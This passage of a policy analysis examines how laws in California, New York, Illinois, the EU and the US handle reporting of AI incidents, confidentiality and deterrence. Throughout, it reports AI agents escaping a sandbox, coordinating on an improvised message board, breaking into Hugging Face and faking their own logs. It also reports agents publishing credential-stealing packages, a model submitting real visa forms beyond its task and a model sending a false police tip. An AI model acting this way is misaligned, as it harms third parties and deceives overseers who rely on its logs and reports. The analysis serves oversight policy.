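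It would still miss companies that have never trained a frontier model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that those companies need attention too. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that could change its strategy as it spread. The developer of such a model may never learn what it did after people downloaded it. In that case the developer doesn't know more than its overseers, and a duty on developers would produce few reports.

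Other industries deal with this by collecting reports from many sources. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. For farm pesticides, the sources include agricultural workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals, because the harm is spread so widely. California has made a start by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents through the same portal as developers, on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). But someone who finds that a small open model has caused trouble has no frontier model to report.

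### What counts as an incident in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report "critical safety incidents". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states have enacted their laws. Arnold and Llerena write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the three laws define the term identically. The definition has four categories. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model.

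| Event | What else has to be true | Does the Hugging Face incident qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them | Somebody is injured or dies | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or damage exceeds $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Somebody is injured or dies | No, because nobody was hurt |
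| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

The answer therefore depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, an investigation published in late August by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes it much easier to argue that they deceived OpenAI.

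The next condition concerns testing, and KQED reads it as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the wording better. The law excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. But developers describe their own tests, so a developer could widen the exclusion by stating in advance that a test also looks for deception.

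The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. A break-in that injured no one falls far short of 50 deaths. Nobody knows how to measure one incident's contribution to such a risk, so two honest developers could disagree about the same logs.

The law requires a report only if every condition holds, so a developer can find each one plausible and still conclude that it has nothing to report. Suppose its lawyers put the chance of deception at 70%, the chance that the testing exclusion doesn't apply at 80%, and the chance of materially increased risk at 30%. If these are independent, the chance that the law requires a report is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 17%.

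State officials also concluded that the law did not apply. On 10 August, before the investigators published what they had found in the logs, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He may have been right, given the last condition, but the timing supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint. A report is meant to produce the facts, but this definition requires someone to know them before the developer has to report.

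### What counts as an incident in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. LawAI explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses, and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

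- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in EU law, and nothing made public suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The only remaining ground for a report is harm to property, which seems to mean physical property, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

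The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its guidelines also count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model or its physical infrastructure. Although this could refer only to attacks on a model, LawAI argues that it also covers attacks by one, because the guidelines' examples include self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, similarly calls for a report if a model's involvement led, even indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither document binds the courts or settles how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

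A further difficulty is that the Act clearly applies only to models on the EU market. OpenAI's internal model was not for sale, but Sol had been on sale since at least 9 July, before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI concludes that Sol's involvement is the more natural reason for the incident to fall under the Act, and that OpenAI's report then had to cover the internal model too, because a report that left out the model mainly responsible would be of little use. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument for reporting nothing.

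California's law covers frontier models that a developer uses only internally, but it counts very few events as incidents. EU law counts more events as incidents, at least as the Commission reads it, but may not cover a model that never goes on sale.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Nor has it said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason. OpenAI may also have reported the Hugging Face incident only because it had little to lose, since Hugging Face had discovered the attack itself and OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long. That report is therefore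 weak evidence of how OpenAI handles incidents that nobody else has noticed.

### Observable events and the developer's opinion

LawAI wants California to require reports of certain events when they occur, whether or not they cause harm:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to an unreleased model's weights, changes them or copies them out;
- a model gets around its developer's controls;
- a model carries out a cyberattack on its own;
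- critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption.

Developers would also report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributed, if the harm fell within a category of catastrophic risk or came from automated AI research. This requirement would apply even if fewer than 50 people died.

The Hugging Face incident meets this test twice, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls and then attacked another company. An engineer could establish both facts without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

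Observable triggers also make silence riskier for the developer. Suppose reporting an incident costs $200,000 in staff time and scrutiny, and an unreported incident has a 50% chance of becoming public. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million. If the law plainly covers the incident, silence costs up to $500,000 on average, so reporting is cheaper. If the duty to report depends on whether the incident materially increased catastrophic risk, the state must also prove that it did. If it has a 20% chance of succeeding, the average fine drops to at most $100,000, which is less than the cost of reporting.

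The US government has taken a similar approach in voluntary guidance. In October 2026, three federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST, defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

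Anthropic disclosed a good example the same month. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete applications between May and August. Nobody was hurt and nothing suggests deception, so SB 53 would not require a report, though Hoefer thinks the case looks a lot like a control incident.

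Even this definition leaves the developer some discretion. It has to decide which actions were "significant" and which were uninstructed, and the second can be hard to judge from outside. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack a real company, so an overseer would need to see the instructions to know which actions went beyond them. The guidance also excludes cases where the main cause was an attacker, such as someone who hid instructions in a web page that the agent read. Those cases deserve different treatment, but the developer holds the logs that would show whether an attacker was the main cause, and it may prefer to blame an outsider.

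A list of observable events covers only what its drafters could imagine. LawAI suggests two remedies. One is to let Cal OES add categories by regulation, without waiting for a new law. (An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust parts of the law by regulation, but legislators removed that power.) The other is a catch-all duty to report anything that, in the developer's opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security.

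LawAI argues that the catch-all creates no legal uncertainty, because a developer knows its own opinion. That is true, but a duty that depends on the developer's opinion is hard to enforce, since the state would have to prove what the developer believed. An internal message calling an incident alarming might be enough proof, but using such messages as evidence could discourage staff from writing them. The catch-all seems worth adding to the list, but much too weak to replace it.

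### Near misses

Wei and Heim divide an incident into four stages. A hazard is a condition in the system, such as a flaw in a sandbox. It becomes a situation when something exposes it to the outside environment, for example when a developer runs capable agents in that sandbox. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as an escape that a second barrier stops. The last stage is a harm event, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. State laws mostly require reports at this stage, when the harm may already be public.

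Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a developer's models cause an average of one serious accident and 50 near misses a year, and a new safeguard halves both rates. The chance of a year without a serious accident rises from 37% to 61%, so one such year is weak evidence that the safeguard works. Near misses would fall from about 50 to about 25. The yearly count usually varies by about 7 around 50, so a drop of 25 would very rarely happen by chance.

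The number of near misses a developer reports depends on how hard it looks for them. If two developers each have 100 near misses, and one detects 60% of them while the other detects 10%, the first reports 60 and the second reports 10. An overseer who ranks them by their reports will think the more careful developer is the more dangerous one. Publishing the ranking would make this worse by giving both developers a reason to look less. Near-miss reports are much more useful for tracking one developer over time, if it also reports any change in its monitoring.

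GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and covering models in training, evaluation and internal use. Deciding what counts as a near miss is difficult. The federal guidance defines a control near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident. For the EU, LawAI would include near misses that indicate a material increase in the systemic risk a model poses. Both criteria require the same judgement about risk that makes the state laws so uncertain.

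A legislature could avoid much of that by requiring a report whenever a model gets past a control. Developers would list a model's controls before using it, and they would have to report a breach even if the next control held. Under this rule, OpenAI's first report would have been due when the agents got out of the sandbox, whether or not they went on to attack anyone. Developers could respond by listing fewer controls, so the state would need to set a minimum.

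It may be a mistake to extend mandatory reporting much beyond a list of control failures. Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. People who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. This suggests requiring reports of the listed failures and creating a separate voluntary channel for everything else, with enough protection to keep the voluntary reports candid.

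### Too many reports

The usual objection to broad triggers is that they bury important reports under trivial ones. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cyber incident at AI companies.

The objection has some force. Suppose that in one quarter developers have 10 serious incidents and 200 minor ones, all of which meet a broad observable trigger, and the state has the staff to examine 40 reports. If it picks 40 of the 210 at random, it will examine about two of the serious incidents. If a narrower trigger instead leaves the decision to developers, and they report only four of the serious incidents and almost nothing else, the state can examine all four. The narrower trigger does better in this case, even though developers hide six of the ten serious incidents.

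The result reverses if the state can sort the reports. Suppose it can use a few standard questions at the top of each report to set aside 160 of the 200 minor incidents. That leaves 50 reports, 10 of them serious. If the state looks into 40 of those 50, it will examine about eight of the serious incidents. So the breadth of the trigger and the content of the report have to be designed together. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

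Broad triggers also take up developers' time. Arnold and Llerena propose that the broader the trigger, the less each report should require. Existing state laws require so little in a report that developers could report many more events with little extra work, and legislators could reserve narrow categories for the few incidents that need a long report.

Another complaint is that developers would have to report to several governments at once. The Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and OpenAI all opposed SB 53 and argued for a national policy instead, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead. A developer that does so but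 fails to meet the federal standard violates California law, even if the document is only guidance. The October guidance might therefore become binding on some developers if California judged it strict enough.

### How soon

A frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's legislators set a normal deadline of 72 hours, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, which compared the two measures while California's was still a bill. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

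The length of the deadline may matter less than when it starts. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic would probably have met a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery, yet the police had a false tip on file for more than two months and complained about the delay. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives developers more time to report an incident if they monitor their models less closely.

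A developer also has some say over what counts as discovery. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. The company could argue that odd entries in a log are not an incident until someone has worked out what they mean. Similarly, US Securities and Exchange Commission rules give a public company four business days to disclose a cyberattack that is material to investors, starting when the company decides that the attack is material.

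Some incidents may never be discovered unless a developer goes looking. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. LawAI's proposed duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures would help. A simpler addition is to require each report to give the dates when the event occurred, the first alert came and staff concluded that it was an incident. The state could then ask about any long gap between those dates.

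Very short deadlines also have a drawback, because the engineers who understand an incident well enough to report it are usually the ones trying to stop it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require only a simple notice at first, and a thorough report once the developer has dealt with the problem.

### What the report should contain

SB 53 requires a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena say the other state laws require little more.

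If the law had covered the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could have met the requirement for a description by writing that models in an internal test had gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. That statement would have been true, but it would have left out that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board, that some 700 of them joined the attack, that some faked their logs, and that the victim noticed first. A form with one open question makes this kind of selective disclosure easy.

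The remedy is to ask specific questions. The table draws mainly on those that Arnold and Llerena say remained open after OpenAI's first account.

| What the developer should state | What an overseer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Dates of the event, the first alert and the conclusion that it was an incident | Whether the developer missed or ignored early signs |
| Every model involved, including internal ones, and how many agents | Whether the report covers the main culprit |
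| The instructions and incentives the models had, and which safeguards were on | Whether the same thing could happen in ordinary use |
| Which controls failed, which held, and how hard it was to stop the models | How close the incident came to being worse |
| Who detected it, and how | How far to trust this developer's reports of no incidents |
| Earlier events of the same kind | Whether the incident was a one-off |
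| When the developer will resume the work, and with what changes | Whether the danger continues |

A developer can't answer all of this in the first few days. The early notice could cover the dates, the models, who was affected and whether the problem is continuing, which the state also needs to know to sort reports. The full report could cover the rest. The Code of Practice already works roughly like this. Signatories update their first report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and their final report is due within 60 days after it ends. They must also describe the chain of events and analyse its root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

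In California, a developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. If it finds out a week later that the incident was much worse than it first thought, it can leave the milder version on file. This is one of the easiest gaps in the law to close, since it requires only changing "may" to "shall".

Detailed answers also depend on preserved records. If agents can fake their logs, a developer may report something false without knowing it. The federal guidance therefore recommends tamper-resistant logs and an analysis of root causes before the system goes back into operation. GovAI proposes that the law specify which data developers must keep and require more reliable ways to tell which agent did what. LawAI suggests keeping the evidence for five years.

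If a report has no required questions, the developer decides which questions anyone can answer. OpenAI voluntarily let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from their work. But it limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. OpenAI may have had good reasons for these terms, such as protecting its security measures, but they excluded most of the questions about the company itself, where a developer has the most to lose.

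### What California has done since

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed as a bill. OpenAI appears to have changed its mind because the incident was worse than it expected, and that may be the real reason. A stricter law would also burden OpenAI less than it would have a year earlier, because its own worst incident was already public and the law would reveal its competitors' incidents too.

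On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In Executive Order N-9-26, he called for updating the definition of critical safety incidents to cover losses of control like the one at OpenAI, and LawAI wrote its proposals in response.

The state's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November, including expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to order an emergency shutdown (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations do not change the law. Until the legislature amends SB 53, a developer whose agents break into another company without injuring anyone can still decide that it has nothing to report.

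## Who should receive which information

A developer may answer the same question differently depending on who will read the answer. It may lose customers if it admits a fault publicly, but a regulator told in confidence may help contain the problem. A reporting duty must therefore specify who receives each report as well as what it contains.

### Speaking to two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a sender who knows which of two situations is true and makes a claim about it that nobody can check. Two receivers each want to choose the action that fits the true situation. The sender can talk to them privately or publicly. A private claim is credible if the sender would not gain by lying to that receiver in either situation. In public the sender has to tell both receivers the same thing, so credibility depends on its combined gain from lying to both.

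The table applies this to a developer, with invented numbers. Each number is what the developer gains if an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. If the number is negative, the developer would rather lie to that audience.

| What the developer knows | Customers | Regulator | Both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its model is good at hacking | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Its model is poor at hacking | −1 | +2 | +1 |
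| Its model has a serious fault | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Its model has no serious fault | +3 | +1 | +4 |

Whatever its model's true hacking ability, a developer wants customers in the security business to think it is strong and the regulator to think it is weak, so neither should believe what the developer says in private. A public claim reaches both audiences. If the model is weak, calling it strong would gain the developer 1 from customers but lose it 2 through new restrictions. If the model is strong, calling it weak would avoid restrictions worth 2 but lose 3 in sales. The developer does better by telling the truth in either case, so its public claim is credible. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and suggest that it may also apply to a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

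A developer will be honest with the regulator about a serious fault in private. The regulator can help with a real fault, and falsely reporting one might lead it to impose needless controls on a sound model. If customers were also listening, a developer with a faulty model would lose 3 in sales by admitting the fault and gain only 1 from the regulator's help. It would deny the fault, so nobody could rely on a public denial. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

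If customers mattered less to the developer, with stakes of 0.5 instead of 3, it would tell the truth in public and customers would learn it too. Confidentiality therefore helps most with faults that the developer would lose a lot by admitting publicly. For small faults, it may only keep customers from finding out.

In this model, a sender that can be honest with each receiver in private can also be honest in public, but this does not hold in general. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) allows three types of sender instead of two and finds cases where only private talk conveys information.

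A developer may also prefer to say nothing, even when people would believe what it said. Suppose that without any statement, customers assume the model is good at hacking and the regulator assumes it is not. Silence then earns the developer 3 if the model is strong and 2 if it is weak, while an honest public statement earns it 1 either way. Farrell and Gibbons expect a sender in this position to refuse to speak in public, though it may still make meaningless statements in private. A regulator told privately that a model is poor at hacking could ask the developer to repeat this in its marketing. If the developer declines, the regulator should give the private reassurance little weight.

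### When competitors are listening

Farrell and Gibbons also discuss a firm that talks to investors while a possible competitor listens. The competitor would not believe the firm in private, because the firm always wants to discourage it from entering the market. If investors matter more to the firm, their presence keeps the firm's public claims honest, and the competitor learns something from those claims. If the competitor matters more, its presence makes the firm's public claims useless to investors.

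Competition can also discourage a developer from publishing safety results that it can prove, because those results may reveal capability. A log showing that a model stayed within its limits during week-long tasks also shows that the model can work for a week. Competitors may also want to copy a safeguard that stops nearly every attack.

This changes what deployers can infer from silence. In the earlier example with five equally likely safety grades, every developer except the worst published. Now suppose that publishing a grade of 5 would reveal a valuable method to competitors and reduce the developer's payoff by 4.5. The developer would get 0.5 from publishing and 1 from staying silent if deployers assumed the worst, so it stays silent.

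If only the developers with grades 1 and 5 were silent, deployers would value a silent developer's model at 3, so a developer with grade 2 would stay silent too. That lowers the value to 2.67, and developers with grades 3 and 4 still do better by publishing. A silent developer may now have the safest model or one of the two least safe, so deployers would be wrong to treat silence as proof of a bad result. The developers with grades 1 and 2 benefit because deployers can't distinguish them from the one with grade 5, which gets much less than its model is worth.

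The overseer can restore the original result by providing an audience that developers can inform without competitors finding out. If the developer with grade 5 could prove its grade in confidence and lose nothing by it, it would do so, and the developers with poor models could no longer hide by staying silent. Information disclosed to every deployer would not stay confidential, because a competitor can become a customer. The trusted auditor suggested earlier, who publishes only a grade, would be safer.

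### Matching information to recipients

An overseer has the strongest claim to information it can act on. The main reasons to withhold information are that someone could misuse it or that it contains trade secrets. The public can rarely act on technical details directly, but it needs enough information to judge developers and the officials who supervise them. The table suggests how to divide information among recipients on this basis.

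| Information | Public | Regulator | Deployers | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests, and whether the model crossed each limit | Yes, to hold developers and regulators to account | Yes, to decide which results to examine | Yes, to choose a model | Yes, since it gives away few trade secrets |
| Full results on weapons and hacking | No, because criminals could use them to choose a model | Yes, because it can restrict release | Only results that affect their own product, to limit misuse | Test methods but not scores, which reveal capability |
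| Weaknesses in safeguards | After a fix, to limit misuse | At once, so that it can warn others | At once, but only what they need to protect themselves | In confidence, if their models share the weakness |
| Training data and methods | A summary, for accountability | Details on request, to check the developer's claims | Known gaps that affect their use | No, because these are trade secrets |
| Internal models | Yearly totals, which show the scale of use | Capabilities, uses and safeguards, because no customer can check them | No, because they cannot use the models | No, because this would reveal the developer's lead |
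| Incidents | A short account once the danger has passed | The full account, so that it can investigate | Early warning if they use the model | The cause and the remedy, so that they can prevent a repeat |

The regulator gets the most information in every row, which makes sense only if it can handle it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says a government recipient needs secure systems, technical skill, the resources and legal power to respond, and independence. It adds that different agencies may suit different subjects. A biosecurity agency might be the right recipient for pathogen test results but have no use for a report about stolen credentials.

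### The 2024 proposal and current law

Kolt and colleagues proposed an early version of these tiers, which they called differential disclosure. Governments would see everything, including details of training runs. Other developers and independent experts would see information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but not about how a developer built its model. Only developers that contributed reports would receive any, which would give developers a reason to join. To protect reputations, reports to competitors could leave out the developer's name, though readers might guess it from the tests. The proposal had no separate tier for deployers or the public.

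An executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to report their training activities and safety tests to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. States and the European Union have since written their own reporting rules, which adopt some of the tiers.

LawAI explains that under California's SB 53, Cal OES and the attorney general can share incident reports with federal authorities, the legislature and governor, and other California agencies where "appropriate". They may not share them with other developers whose models could fail in the same way, and it is debatable whether they may share them with other states. The law does not authorise them to share the summaries of internal-use assessments at all.

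The public gets only an annual aggregate of the incident reports. Suppose it shows that one of five developers had an incident. A deployer with no other information would put the chance that its own supplier was responsible at 20%, which is hardly enough to act on. The other four developers could clear themselves by publicly denying an incident, and the fifth's silence would then stand out. But the fifth could issue a false denial, and confidentiality might keep the state from correcting it.

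LawAI wants the state to be able to send confidential alerts to developers that share a vulnerability, and to publish anonymised findings when they are urgent as well as once a year. The alerts would restore the part of Kolt and colleagues' proposal that California left out. They could also prompt other companies to look for their own incidents, as OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in did.

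Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets European regulators exchange confidential information with authorities in other countries, provided that the two sides have an arrangement to protect it. LawAI notes that they could pass some incident information to their American counterparts. US officials might then learn about an incident that no American law required the developer to report. But the exchange is optional, and European regulators can pass on only what they know, which is a limitation because developers may not report incidents to them, as OpenAI did not with the RubyGems incident.

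### The US testing framework

The US government has chosen much more secrecy for its own tests. In June, the White House told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get it, and help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. By its own terms, the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

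Officials finished the framework around the start of August and did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. Even the companies at the White House meeting had to rely on memory because officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents.

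Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out almost everything of interest. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, despite a September agreement with the non-profit.

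Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the withheld records total only 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself, and 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access. The government's stated reasons for withholding them were national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential business information, and the privacy of presidential deliberations and legal advice.

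### Two parties with private information

Under this framework, the government also has private information. It knows how hard its tests are, where it set the threshold and how each model performed. When a developer releases a model after a review, the public has to judge the review as well as the model.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Both a strict review and a lax one would clear 95% of safe models, but the strict review would clear 10% of unsafe models and the lax review 80%. If the public knows that the review is strict, clearance raises the probability of safety to 90%. If it knows that the review is lax, the probability rises only to 54%. If it thinks the two kinds of review are equally likely, the probability rises to 68%, barely enough for the deployer in the basic game to adopt the model. In that case, clearance also reduces the public's confidence that the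 review is strict from 50% to 37.5%, because a lax review clears more models.

The unraveling argument also applies to governments. A strict government would gain by showing how strict it is, so secrecy suggests a lax review. But a government, like a developer, may have good reasons for secrecy, and these are much stronger for some facts than for others. Publishing the questions in a hacking test could do real damage. It is harder to see the harm in publishing the framework's legal basis or the list of offices that take part in a review. Secrecy about these is therefore a worse sign than secrecy about the test questions.

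The government has little reason to contradict a developer that exaggerates its results if the government wants the model released or has already cleared it, though the public might hope it would. The order also calls for nondisclosure requirements, and outsiders don't know whom they bind.

Anthropic and the government have given accounts that are hard to reconcile. Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test one of its models and been assured that the model was safe. The government then imposed export controls. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that the government justified them with verbal evidence and no report of an expert-led evaluation. Anthropic may have given the assurances too much weight, or the government may have acted on weak evidence. Outsiders had no test report that could settle the question.

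Secrecy about the terms also makes a developer's silence harder to interpret. One of the questions in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That was the main uncertainty when Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. If the terms had been public, the institute could have judged much more easily whether Anthropic was free to share the model.

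### The arguments for and against secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed hacking benchmarks could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems. Developers could also train their models to pass a published test. The government also has a reason to keep the names of its trusted partners secret, since it says they come from developers' confidential customer lists. Thieves could use those names to work out where to look for a model that is not yet on sale. As the example of a serious fault shows, developers may also be more honest with the government if their disclosures stay confidential.

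Most of the objections concern the rules around the tests. Semafor notes that governments do not use secret methods to approve drugs or test the safety of cars. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without outside oversight. Allen adds that the administration has a record of favouring some companies and retaliating against others. Even if officials act fairly, nobody outside the executive branch can confirm it.

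Secrecy also puts some developers at a disadvantage. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. A company that was not at the meeting can't prepare for a review whose terms it hasn't seen. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), even participants have limited ability to challenge a decision that their model is covered, because the record is classified and there is no defined standard.

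Semafor offers a less worrying explanation, that the government does not have much to hide yet because its methods are still at an early stage. If so, publishing the framework would do little harm beyond some embarrassment.

These arguments support keeping the test questions, detailed scores and partner lists secret, but they do not justify withholding the whole framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not say that the framework must be classified. The government could publish the definition of a covered model, the legal basis, the steps of a review and a way to appeal, after removing any passage that would help an attacker.

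The government could also publish how many models it reviewed and how many it cleared at the first attempt. In the example, a strict review clears about 53% of models and a lax one about 88%. If the government reported that it had cleared five out of ten, the public could be fairly sure that the review was strict, since a lax one would have less than a 1% chance of clearing five or fewer. This assumes that about half of the models submitted are safe, which the public would have to judge from other evidence.

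## How to keep reports truthful

A regulator that receives confidential reports has to decide whether to believe them, but the developer that wrote them usually holds the evidence that could prove them wrong. The regulator can penalize lying, reduce what the developer loses by being honest, or get better at finding out what the developer left out.

### When hiding does not pay

Suppose a developer gains $50 million by leaving a serious fault out of a report, and the state has a 10% chance of finding out. Hiding the fault does not pay if

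chance of detection × penalty > gain from hiding

so the penalty must exceed $500 million. If the developer would also lose the $50 million once the fault came out, a penalty above $450 million is enough.

California's SB 53 scales fines to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. With a 10% chance of detection, the maximum fine deters a developer only if it gains less than $100,000 by hiding something. Even certain detection would not deter one that gains $50 million. The clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under it for failing to.

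SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to the text held by AGORA, the ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue, and showing a statement was wrong would not be enough to win.

European fines are much larger. The Commission can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*). The 3% limit passes $500 million once turnover reaches about $17 billion. A developer with a turnover of $5 billion could be fined at most $150 million, so it would be deterred only if the chance of detection were above one in three. The fines also apply to developers that intentionally or negligently give the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act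 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). But these are maximums, and the Commission has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026, so developers can't yet tell how close to the maximum its fines will be.

Besides being fined, a developer that lied may lose customers and be sued by victims. LawAI sees an arguable case for applying the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to developers whose agents break into other companies' systems, although courts would first have to settle hard questions about intent. These losses deter hiding a fault only to the extent that they exceed what the developer would lose by reporting it, since customers who object to the fault itself would also leave after an honest report. In the example, California's fine would be enough if exposure also cost the developer $499 million in lost trust. That is possible for a company whose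 business depends on its reputation for safety, but a state can't count on it.

### Lower fines for developers that report themselves

A state can also reduce the fine for a developer that confesses. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who decide whether to commit a harmful act and then whether to report it. Someone who reports pays a fixed amount r. The authority examines everyone else with probability p and collects a larger amount s from each violator it finds. A violator reports if r is no more than p × s.

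Suppose the developer's $50 million now comes from breaking a rule, for example by skipping a safeguard it had promised to use. If the fine is $500 million and the chance of detection is 10%, a developer that hides the violation expects to pay $50 million. If the state reduces the fine to $50 million or slightly less for developers that confess, the developer will confess. This reduction of about 90% hardly weakens deterrence, because a violator still expects to pay about as much as before.

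The state now learns of every violation instead of one in ten, and needs to examine only developers that have not confessed. Kaplow and Shavell prove that by adding self-reporting in this way, a state can match the deterrence of any scheme that lacks it, at a lower cost. In AI, the early warning may matter more than the savings, because the state can act on a danger it knows about.

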